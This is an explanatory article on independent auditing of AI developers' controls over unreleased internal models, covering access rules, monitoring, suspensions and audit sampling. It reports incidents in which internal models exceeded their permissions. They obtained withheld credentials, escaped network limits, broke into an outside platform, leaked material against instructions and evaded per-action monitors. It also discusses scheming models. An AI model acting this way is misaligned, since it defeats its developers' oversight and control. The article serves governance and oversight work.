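# Third-Party Audits of How AI Developers Control Their Unreleased Models

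## Unreleased models inside AI companies and the audit of processes

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, use them internally before selling them, and some they never sell. In a third-party audit of this internal use, someone independent of the company examines its rules on who and what may use an unreleased model and checks whether the company followed them. The auditor reads policies, approvals and access records, watches systems operate and questions staff. This work doesn't require the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Accountants have examined companies' books in a similar way for generations, but the practice has barely begun for frontier AI.

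The American developer Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses it as the opening example of a model in internal use for at least six weeks before its announcement. Some outsiders also had access, but only by invitation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, some external pilot users had earlier versions, and outside testers, including government organisations, examined the model.

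Anthropic had let staff use new versions of earlier models as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory. It kept this model out of its agentic tools (software that lets a model act on computers by itself, such as by writing and running code) for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic lifted the restriction after research leadership reviewed the team's recommendation. Over the following weeks, staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents. When asked to stop one evaluation job, the model stopped all users' similar jobs. It also posted internal technical material publicly against a user's wishes, and in several cases obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Nearly all of the incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic judged the risk manageable but conceded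 that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour.

Companies keep models private for varying lengths of time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, as Delaney and colleagues note. GPT-5 was private for at least three weeks, the time one outside tester had access, and possibly longer. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had two unreleased successors to its Mythos 5 model, one of them "heavily used" by staff. Some models may never be released. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff who doubt that their companies' newest models can ever be released safely.

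### Why internal use carries risks of its own

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The paper argues that this stage may be riskier than public release, even though it seems more cautious.

Before selling a model, a developer trains it to refuse harmful requests and restricts what it can do. The version used inside the company may lack some of these safeguards. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with experiments. Safeguards often reduce a model's capability, and a company has less reason to accept that loss for its own staff than for customers who can damage its reputation.

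Internal models may also have more permissions than a public chatbot, which cannot edit its maker's training code. They may be able to read the company's code, write new code, start experiments on its computers and perhaps alter the systems meant to monitor them. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was conjecture, since in 2025 they could find no public evidence of what internal models had access to. The Mythos Preview incidents provide some evidence that at least one developer ran internal models in tools with enough access to leak material and destroy colleagues' work. Stix and colleagues also suspected that companies might hardly assess models before internal use. That looks too strong in this case, because the developer held a dedicated review, though it was new and short.

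Developers also use these models for AI research, including building the next model. In its first assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment risks, Anthropic said the model was used heavily within the company for coding, generating data and other agentic work. If a model that writes training code or prepares training data has a hidden flaw, its successor may inherit it. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, because such a model would try to avoid detection while its access grew. Faster research also leaves people less time to check each step.

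Delaney and colleagues consider both misbehaviour by the AI and insider threats, in which an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with it. Either could lead to sabotaged research, a cyberattack, a weapons project, or the weights being copied outside the company. Because the two threats overlap, a record of who and what can access a model, and with which permissions, helps an auditor assess both.

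All this is hard for outsiders because they would notice so little of it. They can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, researchers' experiments and press coverage. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal model produces none of these, so regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which systems exist or what they do. Keeping a model for internal use also does not guarantee that it is safe, as an Anthropic spokesperson said in November, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

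### The conflict over secrecy

Publishing more helps up to a point, but developers have good reasons to withhold some of what outsiders most want to see. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards. A detailed account of research methods would help competitors. A dishonest employee could use a description of how the company monitors its staff to avoid detection, so Delaney and colleagues would send that part of a risk report to regulators in a confidential annex.

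Companies also have worse reasons to withhold information. A company that is ahead of its competitors may not want anyone to know how far ahead it is, and Stix and colleagues expect this incentive to grow. Readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph protects the public or the company.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders are right to distrust a company that assesses itself. They propose an intermediary who sees the private material and publishes a conclusion about it. Anthropic has tried a small version of this. In a later edition of its alignment risk assessment for Mythos Preview, it undertook to show the redacted passages to its technical staff and some external reviewers, and to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is useful, but it tests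 only what the company left out of one document, and does not address the much larger question of whether the company follows its rules from day to day.

### Testing, auditing, certifying and investigating

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of outside scrutiny, and the differences matter a good deal here.

Testing a model means giving it tasks and observing what it does. Outside groups tested Mythos Preview this way, examining its cyberattack abilities among other things. Their findings concern the model's behaviour under the conditions they chose.

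Auditing a process means checking what the company did. An auditor could check Anthropic's 24-hour review, for example, without prompting the model. She would ask for a list of every model version that had entered the agentic tools since February, pick some, and ask for the test findings, the leadership's decision and the time the block was lifted for each.

Certifying a management system is broader and usually shallower. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for example, a certification body checks that an organisation has the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews the standard requires, then issues a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI in general, so a reader cannot infer from it that staff followed the access rules for a particular unreleased model.

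An investigation starts from something that has already gone wrong. According to unwire.hk, OpenAI disclosed in November that an internal research model had got past the limits on its network access, and that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. An investigator would want to know how the model got past them, who noticed and how fast they acted. Even very detailed answers might cover only that failure.

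A process can be followed exactly as written and still fail at its purpose, as the Mythos Preview review illustrates. According to Anthropic, the review took place, the team reported and leadership made its decision before the block was lifted. An auditor who checked only those steps would have found nothing wrong. But the review missed the worst behaviour, partly because its tests did not push the model hard enough in long sessions of independent work.

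Model tests can miss risks because they cover only the models a developer hands over. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "portfolio blindness", where an evaluator can correctly find the flagship product well controlled while a riskier model, variant or internal tool runs elsewhere in the company. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its models. Process assurance, an independent conclusion about whether controls exist and work, is only part of that programme, but most current assessments neglect it. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first real audits in the field. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that existing external assurance largely leaves out the risks of using models internally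 before release.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Accountants have carefully defined terms for this kind of work, and most of them also apply to audits of AI developers. The main international source is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial figures.

A control is a rule, step or mechanism meant to prevent or detect a stated failure, such as Anthropic's block on agentic use until the review had finished. Criteria are the benchmarks an auditor uses to judge the controls, such as "no new model enters agentic tools before research leadership has reviewed the findings". The auditor, whom the standard calls the practitioner, gathers the evidence and draws the conclusion. The auditee, or "responsible party", is the company answerable for what the auditor examines. Report users are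 the people who will rely on the result, such as directors, regulators, insurers or customers. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the company's management, first measures the subject against the criteria. The auditor then concludes whether the result is free of material misstatement. SOC 2 reports, which are familiar to buyers of cloud software, come from attestation engagements.

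Misstatement includes omission. If management claimed that every internal model had passed its review but left two models off the list, the claim would be misstated even if every entry were correct.

The standard also separates two degrees of confidence, reasonable assurance and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, though not to zero. She then gives an opinion in positive form, that the company held the required reviews in all material respects. For limited assurance, she does less work and accepts more risk. She gives her conclusion in negative form, that nothing came to her attention that would lead her to believe the company had skipped the reviews. This is weaker than it may sound, because an auditor who looks in fewer places has fewer chances to find anything. Brundage and colleagues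 propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, partly to make such differences clear to readers of AI audits.

### Where the comparison with financial audits breaks down

In a financial audit, management draws up the company's accounts, an independent accountant checks them, and investors who will never see the ledgers rely on the accountant's opinion. This is encouraging for AI because it shows that outsiders can routinely examine very sensitive information without publishing it. But financial audits have also failed catastrophically, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples. They also describe an "expectations gap" between a public that takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud and auditors who promise much less.

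The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on criteria. Accounting has settled rules on when to record a sale or how to value a debt, and although accountants argue about hard cases, they mostly agree on what they are checking. AI safety has no similar rules for how much testing should precede internal use, or how many people should have access to a helpful-only model. Even for disclosure, which is an easier problem, there is no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). An auditor can check a developer against its own policy, but then the developer sets the standard, and a lax policy is easy to meet.

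Even a policy written in good faith may not define what counts as compliance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires it to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's statement in its launch announcement that many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks. The post argues that this earlier access already counted as public deployment, so the discussion came late. An auditor could use access records to establish when each partner got access, but could not find for or against the company until somebody settled what "public deployment" means.

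A financial auditor can also ask a client's bank to confirm a balance, but usually nobody outside an AI developer has a record of which models its staff ran last month. Financial accounts cover a fixed period, whereas internal AI systems, as Kwon and Casper stress, can change continuously, without the release dates and version numbers that customers demand. An auditor may therefore finish checking one version after the company has moved on to another.

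An audit of processes can still be useful. Whether a named person approved access before it began is a factual question, and an honest answer is worth having even while experts disagree about how dangerous the model is. But that answer is narrower than most people hope for when they ask whether a company has its models under control. What can an outsider truthfully certify from records, systems and people alone?

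## Turning rules for internal use into controls that can be tested

An outside auditor can confirm that a company followed a rule only if the rule states what should happen and the company keeps a record when it does. If the rule is that nobody runs a new model before a safety reviewer has signed, the auditor can check that each model has a signature and that the signature came before the first run. She can't check a promise to "handle powerful models responsibly" this way, because it doesn't specify what the company should do. Much of the work therefore happens before the audit, when the developer turns its policy into controls.

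### One model, from first checkpoint to wide use

A training run regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints. When one looks good enough that researchers want to use it, the first control is an inventory entry, where staff record an identifier, the location of the weights and an owner. Every later control depends on this one, because a model missing from the inventory will also be missing from the auditor's list. Variants need their own entries, since a helpful-only version can be riskier than the checkpoint it came from.

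Staff next run capability and alignment checks, which test what the model can do and whether it behaves as they intended. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published policies, developers typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. The auditor checks that the team finished the required tests on this checkpoint, not an earlier one, before anyone relied on the results. She need not rerun the tests herself.

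An access grant is easy to confuse with approval to deploy. An access grant lets a particular person or agent reach the model, perhaps ten evaluators at first, while approval to deploy lets the company use the model for ordinary work. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) from internal deployment, where employees use models for practical work, and requires a safety review to move between them. Anthropic's 24-hour block on agentic use of Mythos Preview was the same kind of control.

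Approval should also specify what the model may access. Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can give it access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. A control might start every agent with no permissions and require separate approval for dangerous permissions, such as changing training code. The record for this control is the agent's configuration and its history of changes.

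Logs preserve what the agent then did, and an auditor's main question is whether they cover every run. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously monitored all runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations above a certain level of capability. The company said monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. This gives teams a reason to want exemptions, so an auditor would compare the list of running jobs with the list of monitored ones.

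Some exceptions will be sensible, such as when a researcher has to switch off a monitor to repair it. An exception control requires her to write down the reason, get someone else's approval beforehand and set an end date. Without this control, staff can relabel any breach as an exception after the fact.

Incident escalation needs a deadline and someone with the authority to act. In August, OpenAI described an arrangement in which the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. The company expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

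Suspension is the easiest control to observe. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. The company built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not each need their own off switch. An auditor could ask for a drill and time it. Restarting takes more judgment. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused a broad class of research jobs and decided one by one which could resume. If staff recorded those decisions, an auditor could check the approval for each job.

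### What the developers have committed to

Published policies cover some of these steps in detail and others barely at all. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. A report must cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that its risks, from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research, could "significantly exceed" those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes a similar determination between reports, it must publish an analysis of the model within 30 days.

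The 30-day deadline is easy to check, but the period starts only when Anthropic reaches a determination, so a company that never reaches one never misses the deadline. A supplementary control could close most of this gap by requiring each inventory entry to state, with reasons and a date, whether the model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed. The answer would still be a judgment, but an auditor could check that someone had made it and when.

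Other parts of the policy are easier to test. Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, updating its board every quarter on reports of noncompliance, and commissioning a third-party review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures, so each report gives an auditor new, specific claims to test.

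However, some of the strictest language on internal use does not bind Anthropic. For models that could automate AI research, the policy recommends controls that limit even the chief executive's ability to bypass an internal usage policy. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. An auditor who treated it as a company rule would be testing Anthropic against a commitment it has not made.

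OpenAI has spread its commitments over several documents. Under one of them, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An auditor can check who recommended the safeguards and who made the decision, but whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks is a matter of judgment.

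OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that come from models circumventing oversight. An auditor examining an unreleased model would therefore first have to ask whether the framework applied and who decided. Where it does apply, OpenAI must document why it considers the risks acceptable and include foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For unreleased weights, the framework lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logging. It is weaker on access to models through an interface, where monitoring and logging of new grants "may" happen, so an auditor could not fault OpenAI for omitting them.

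OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule in a post describing its "current implementation", so the company could change the practice without amending any policy. It has said that it will revise the Preparedness Framework to bring the newer safeguards together. Until it does, an auditor would need management to adopt the rule formally before testing against it.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a Google DeepMind commitment that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. DeepMind's framework names three councils as examples. An auditor could use minutes to check whether a council approved a plan, but not whether it was the right council, because the commitment doesn't specify which one must approve it.

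*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Three companies mentioned a related role, but Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and they measure written policies, so companies may do more than the scores reflect. But an outside auditor starts from those policies, and Stelling and colleagues found much of their content too vague to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

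The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide offers a more uniform starting point, with a single format for internal-use risk reports that would work under California law, New York law and the EU's code of practice. A developer would write a report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and the report would have to argue why the deployment was safe. The guide lists indicators to report for each combination of threat and risk factor, and suggests that developers can generally concentrate on their most capable or riskiest internal model. This keeps the work manageable but makes the inventory more important, because someone has to identify that model.

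### When a rule is fit to audit against

The attestation standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, require the rules an auditor uses as benchmarks, called criteria, to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. Relevant criteria bear on the subject, and objective criteria are free from bias. Measurable criteria permit reasonably consistent measurement, in numbers or in words, so that two competent auditors with the same evidence should reach roughly the same conclusion. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the people relying on the report. The international standard, ISAE 3000, lists slightly different requirements with much the same purpose.

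OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model easily passes the first test, because it is closer to what the public wants to know than most rules an auditor could check. It does badly on the other three. The leadership that wants the model finished also decides what is sufficient, two careful auditors could disagree about the same safeguards, and a reader cannot learn from the wording alone which risks count or what evidence would show whether OpenAI kept the promise.

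The 30-minute rule is much more measurable, because an alert, a decision and a pause all happen at specific times (though "conclusively" leaves room for argument). But it is incomplete because it covers only alerts that the monitor raised. A developer could respond to every alert on time even if the monitor missed most incidents. The rule is also less objective than it looks if the team responsible for pausing can adjust what triggers an alert. It therefore needs two more criteria, one for how staff test the monitor and one for who may change its settings.

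Precise rules also expose lapses, which is much of their value. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It reported the lapse, said that the extra time had improved the evaluations, and extended the interval to six months. The longer interval may well be better, but without the original deadline, nobody outside the company could have known that there was a lapse or asked whether the change was a good idea.

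### A worked example: access for 90 days

A hypothetical developer might have a rule that no person or agent gets access to an unreleased model until a named owner and a safety reviewer have approved it, and that access expires after 90 days. This rule contains two controls, approval and expiry, which can fail separately.

| | Approval before access | Expiry after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | Someone uses or copies a model before anyone has considered whether they should | People and agents keep access they no longer need |
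| **Control** | The access system stays closed until the model's owner and a safety reviewer have both approved the request | The system removes access after 90 days unless both approve a new request |
| **Owner of the control** | The model's named owner | The head of access management |
| **Record produced** | Who or what asked, for which model, why and with which permissions; both approvals and their times | Time of the grant, time of removal, any new request |
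| **Test** | Compare approval times with the time access opened; try an unapproved test account | Compare grant and removal times; search for live credentials older than 90 days |
| **Deviation** | Access opened before the second approval, or one person gave both | Access still live after 90 days without a new approval, even if nobody used it |

Suppose an engineer's access opened at 14:10 on 3 March. The owner had approved it at 13:55, but the safety reviewer didn't approve it until 15:30. That is a deviation, even though both approved and nothing went wrong in the 80 minutes before the second approval. Her access should end on 1 June. It is also a deviation if an agent she started is still calling the model on 2 June with its own credential, which nobody has renewed.

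Agents make the rule harder to write because a single job can start hundreds of them, and no reviewer will read hundreds of requests. The developer could instead approve a type of agent for a stated purpose, with fixed permissions and a maximum number running at once. The criteria must then define what counts as the same type, or a team could add powerful new permissions to an agent and keep using the old approval. The developer must also decide who approves access for the model's owner. Administrators who can reach every system should need approval too, because they are the people best placed to get round the rule.

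An auditor would normally test a sample of the grants in the approval system, but that system contains only the grants that went through it. She would therefore also list the accounts that actually used the model and look for an approval for each. She would also notice if a reviewer had approved 60 requests in two minutes. None of those approvals would be a deviation from the rule as written, but they would suggest that the control is badly designed, because it doesn't require the reviewer to examine a request before approving it.

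### The records behind a suspension

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model kept trying to get round restrictions where earlier models would have given up, and in one case it published results publicly on GitHub despite instructions to post them only to Slack. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that examines a whole session and can halt it. Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, OpenAI judged the misses to be low in severity, and it restored limited access.

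The account is candid, and each step in it implies a decision. But the post does not name who decided, date the pause or set out a standard that the model had to meet before it came back. An auditor would ask for:

- **The incident reports.** These should show when someone first noticed each problem and when it reached a person who could stop the model.
- **The pause order.** It should name the person who gave it and the users and agents it covered. Access logs should then show their sessions ending.
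- **The restart standard, with its date.** If staff wrote it after seeing the replay results, the model could hardly have failed.
- **The replay file.** The auditor would want to know how many incidents there were, how staff chose the small set, and who rated the misses. In one "low-severity" miss, the model tried without success to log in to other employees' computing environments for no good reason. She would look for a written definition of low severity, and check whether the person applying it worked for the team that wanted the model back.
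- **The approval to restore access, and every change since.** OpenAI has continued to tune the monitor so that it interrupts less. Users can also let a halted session continue if they think the alarm was false, and each time they do, they overrule a safeguard.

With these records, an auditor could establish whether OpenAI acted in the order it described, whether the right people agreed, and whether anyone asked if the restored model was safe. She could not establish from them that the model was safe.

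In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for putting more of this reasoning into structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

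The procedure around the documents is more concrete. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that someone other than the author of the case writes a dissent report on its possible weaknesses, which the training team must answer. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Staff keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and auditors get enough access to verify the case. OpenAI said it was still putting these guidelines into practice.

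Nearly all of that is testable. An auditor can check that the dissent had a different author, that the team replied, and that every reviewer decided before the run continued. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure the proposal would be enough, but thought full implementation would leave the field far ahead of where it was. The doubt seems right, because a weak argument can pass every step if the reviewers have the same blind spots as whoever wrote it.

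### Do fixed controls age too quickly?

Developers have a serious objection to testable controls, which is that laboratories change their models and tools within weeks, so a control written for a model in spring may be useless by autumn. Anthropic has abandoned fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid", and it found that evaluating every three months pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of better ones. OpenAI had the same problem with its long-running model. Many of the company's safeguards judged one action at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. An auditor could have accurately reported that those safeguards worked as described, even though they were badly out of date.

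Criteria can require a documented decision without dictating its content. A rule might say that before a new model is used in agentic tools, a named reviewer must record which threats she considered, which tests she relied on, what those tests left uncertain and what would make her reopen the decision. The laboratory could then replace its tests every week without breaking the rule. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already includes part of this, since it requires a statement of when a justification may stop holding. If one of those conditions occurs in May, an auditor can check whether anyone reconsidered the decision that month.

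Because the criterion is this flexible, a foolish decision can meet it if properly recorded. Anthropic accepts this limitation in its own annual third-party review, which will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Requiring a dissenting view or a reviewer from outside the team makes foolish decisions less likely, but no wording of the criterion can rule them out.

Developers also need to change the rules themselves. If they keep dated versions, an auditor can judge each event by the rule in force that day. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time, and that unless developers log changes and explain them, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. The objection also applies to fewer controls than it first appears. A better model may make last month's tests obsolete, but it does not make it harder to keep an inventory,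 remove access after 90 days or record who approved a restart.

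## How a SOC 2-style examination works

An accountant who wants to test the 90-day access rule can use a method that buyers of cloud software already rely on. The AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011 for cloud and technology companies, according to *SOC 2*, a page on the software-quality site arc42. A company that hands its payroll data to a software supplier can't inspect the supplier's servers, so it asks for an accountant's report on the supplier's controls. The AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* presents all SOC reports as a way to help with the risks of outsourcing. A developer that uses its own unreleased model isn't outsourcing anything, so an examination of that use has to borrow the method and change some of its parts.

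### Setting up the engagement

Before taking the job, the accounting firm checks that it is independent of the developer, that its staff understand the systems well enough, and that it can expect to get the evidence it needs. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs an assessment firm that sells AI assurance, describes an obvious problem, a firm evaluating controls it helped design. For example, a firm that had built the developer's approval system should decline the job because it would be evaluating its own work.

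The firm and the developer then agree on the scope, which is the system, controls and dates the examination will cover. If the scope covers only the service that paying customers use, every test can pass without anyone examining the research computers where the newest model runs. Desai warns that customers may then mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

Next, management writes a description of the system. Baker Tilly's *AICPA releases System and Organization Controls (SOC) for Cybersecurity guidance* lists five components it must address: software, infrastructure, data, people and procedures. For the access rule, the description would cover the computers that hold the weights, the software that opens and closes access, the logs, the people who approve requests, and the steps for approval and expiry. It would also have to cover AI agents, which don't clearly count as either software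 or people. The auditor checks the description against a separate set of criteria and against what she finds. Leaving out a back route that administrators use would be a misstatement.

Management also signs an assertion, a short statement that the description is fair and that the controls meet the criteria. Only the accountant can add the opinion. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor recalls reading a "SOC 2" from a client's supplier that contained no accountant's opinion. The supplier had compiled an assertion, a description and a list of controls, and passed them off as a SOC 2 report. An AI developer's own account of its internal controls, however detailed, also lacks an accountant's opinion.

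### The trust services criteria

SOC 2 auditors judge controls against standard criteria that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). An examination can cover any one or more of the five categories in the title. Processing integrity concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.

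A set of common criteria applies to all five categories, and every category except security has additional criteria. The common criteria cover general management, such as how the organisation assesses risks and monitors its controls, and technical matters, such as access to systems and changes to them.

The 90-day rule fits easily, because some of the criteria cover how an organisation grants and removes access and prevents unauthorised access. An auditor could test both the approval and expiry of access to an unreleased model without new criteria. The confidentiality category would suit the weights, since it extends to trade secrets and intellectual property. However, none of the five categories covers whether a model is safe to use.

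Many of the criteria depend on whether a control works "to meet the entity's objectives", which in a SOC 2 engagement are the company's commitments to its customers and the related system requirements. These commitments usually appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements. A developer has normally promised its customers nothing about a model they have never heard of. Its published safety policy is a public statement, but whether it counts as a commitment to customers about how a system performs is debatable. Somebody therefore has to write objectives for internal use before the examination, so that the criteria have something to refer to. One such objective could be that no person or agent reaches an unreleased model without two prior approvals.

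The AICPA is now revising the criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft includes AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them earlier.

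The AI material in the draft consists of "points of focus", which are characteristics that help management and auditors apply a criterion. AICPA's existing rules don't require auditors to assess whether a company has addressed each one, and management may adapt those that don't suit the company. If those rules stay the same, the revision will prompt auditors to ask about model monitoring without requiring every developer to do it.

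### A date or a period

A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether management's description is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed at a particular date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often between three and twelve months. It adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout that period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results in detail.

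Suppose the auditor checks the access system on 30 June and sees that it grants access only after two people approve a request. That supports a Type 1 report, but it doesn't show whether an engineer turned the requirement off for a week in April to meet a deadline. A Type 2 report for January to June would have to consider April as well.

A Type 2 examination gives clearly better evidence about behaviour than a Type 1, but it comes late. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A Type 1 examination dated 31 January would have come before this use. A Type 2 examination of the first half of the year would have covered all six weeks, but nobody could have read the report until the summer. Neither could have helped anyone decide in February whether to let staff use the model.

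Some important controls also operate too rarely for a Type 2 report to provide much evidence that they work consistently. In six months, a developer may approve hundreds of access requests but hold only one or two reviews to decide whether a new model can be used in its agentic tools. Even if the auditor examines every review in full and finds no problems, she can't infer from so few that the company would conduct the next one properly under pressure.

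### Four ways to test a control

Auditors mostly rely on four kinds of test, and the access rule can illustrate all of them.

Inquiry means asking people. The safety reviewer might tell the auditor that she always checks an agent's permissions before she approves it. She may be honest but wrong, because people often describe the rule when they think they're describing their habits, and she may not know what her deputy does at weekends. If she has been careless, she also has a reason not to mention it. Auditors therefore don't normally accept inquiry alone as evidence that a control worked. They use it mainly to find out where to look, for example by asking the reviewer what happens when she's on holiday.

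In an observation, the auditor sits beside the reviewer while she handles a request and watches whether she opens the list of permissions. This is better evidence than being told how she does it, but people are careful when someone is watching, and the auditor learns only about the period observed.

Inspection means examining records and settings, such as approval times, access logs and the rules in the access software. It is the main way to learn about past events, and it depends on the records being genuine and complete.

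Reperformance means independently carrying out the control again. The auditor could take the raw time of each access grant, calculate which grants should have expired, and compare that list with the credentials that still work. She could also ask for a test account with no approval and try to reach the model. If she gets in, the control has failed, however well written the policy is.

A sensible auditor combines these methods, but none of them can easily show whether the reviewer's judgment was good. To judge that, the auditor would need an AI specialist to assess the same request independently, and the specialist and the reviewer might reasonably disagree.

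### What 25 clean access grants can show

Suppose the developer made 400 access grants during the period. The auditor picks 25 at random, checks whether each was approved before access opened, and finds no deviations. How much does she now know about the other 375?

Let *p* be the true share of grants that broke the rule. The chance that a single randomly chosen grant is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 are clean is (1 − *p*)^25. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with her result, she sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

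*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The 95% upper bound on the deviation rate is therefore about 11%. If more than 11% of grants were improper, a clean sample of 25 would turn up less than one time in twenty. In a list of 400, this rate would mean about 45 improper grants. (The formula assumes a very large list; an exact calculation for 400 gives 43.) She would need a clean sample of 59 to bring the bound under 5%. If she found one deviation among the 25, the bound would rise to about 18%.

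These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The auditor draws from the full list of grants, and each has the same chance of selection.
- The developer can't influence which grants she picks or repair the records after she has chosen.
- She recognises every deviation she sees. A forged approval time would count as clean.
- She wants to know the overall rate, and all deviations matter equally.

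The last assumption is the most doubtful for unreleased models. In an ordinary company, late approvals usually have no further consequences, so it is reasonable to ask whether they are common. An AI developer may be more worried about a single grant of access that let someone copy the weights.

Sampling is poor at finding rare events. Say exactly three of the 400 grants were improper. The chance that a sample of 25 misses all three is

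(375 × 374 × 373) / (400 × 399 × 398) ≈ 0.82

So about 82% of the time, the auditor would miss all three improper grants and correctly report that she found no deviations. With a sample of 59, she would still miss them about 62% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she would have to examine 253 of the 400 grants, which is so many that she might as well check them all.

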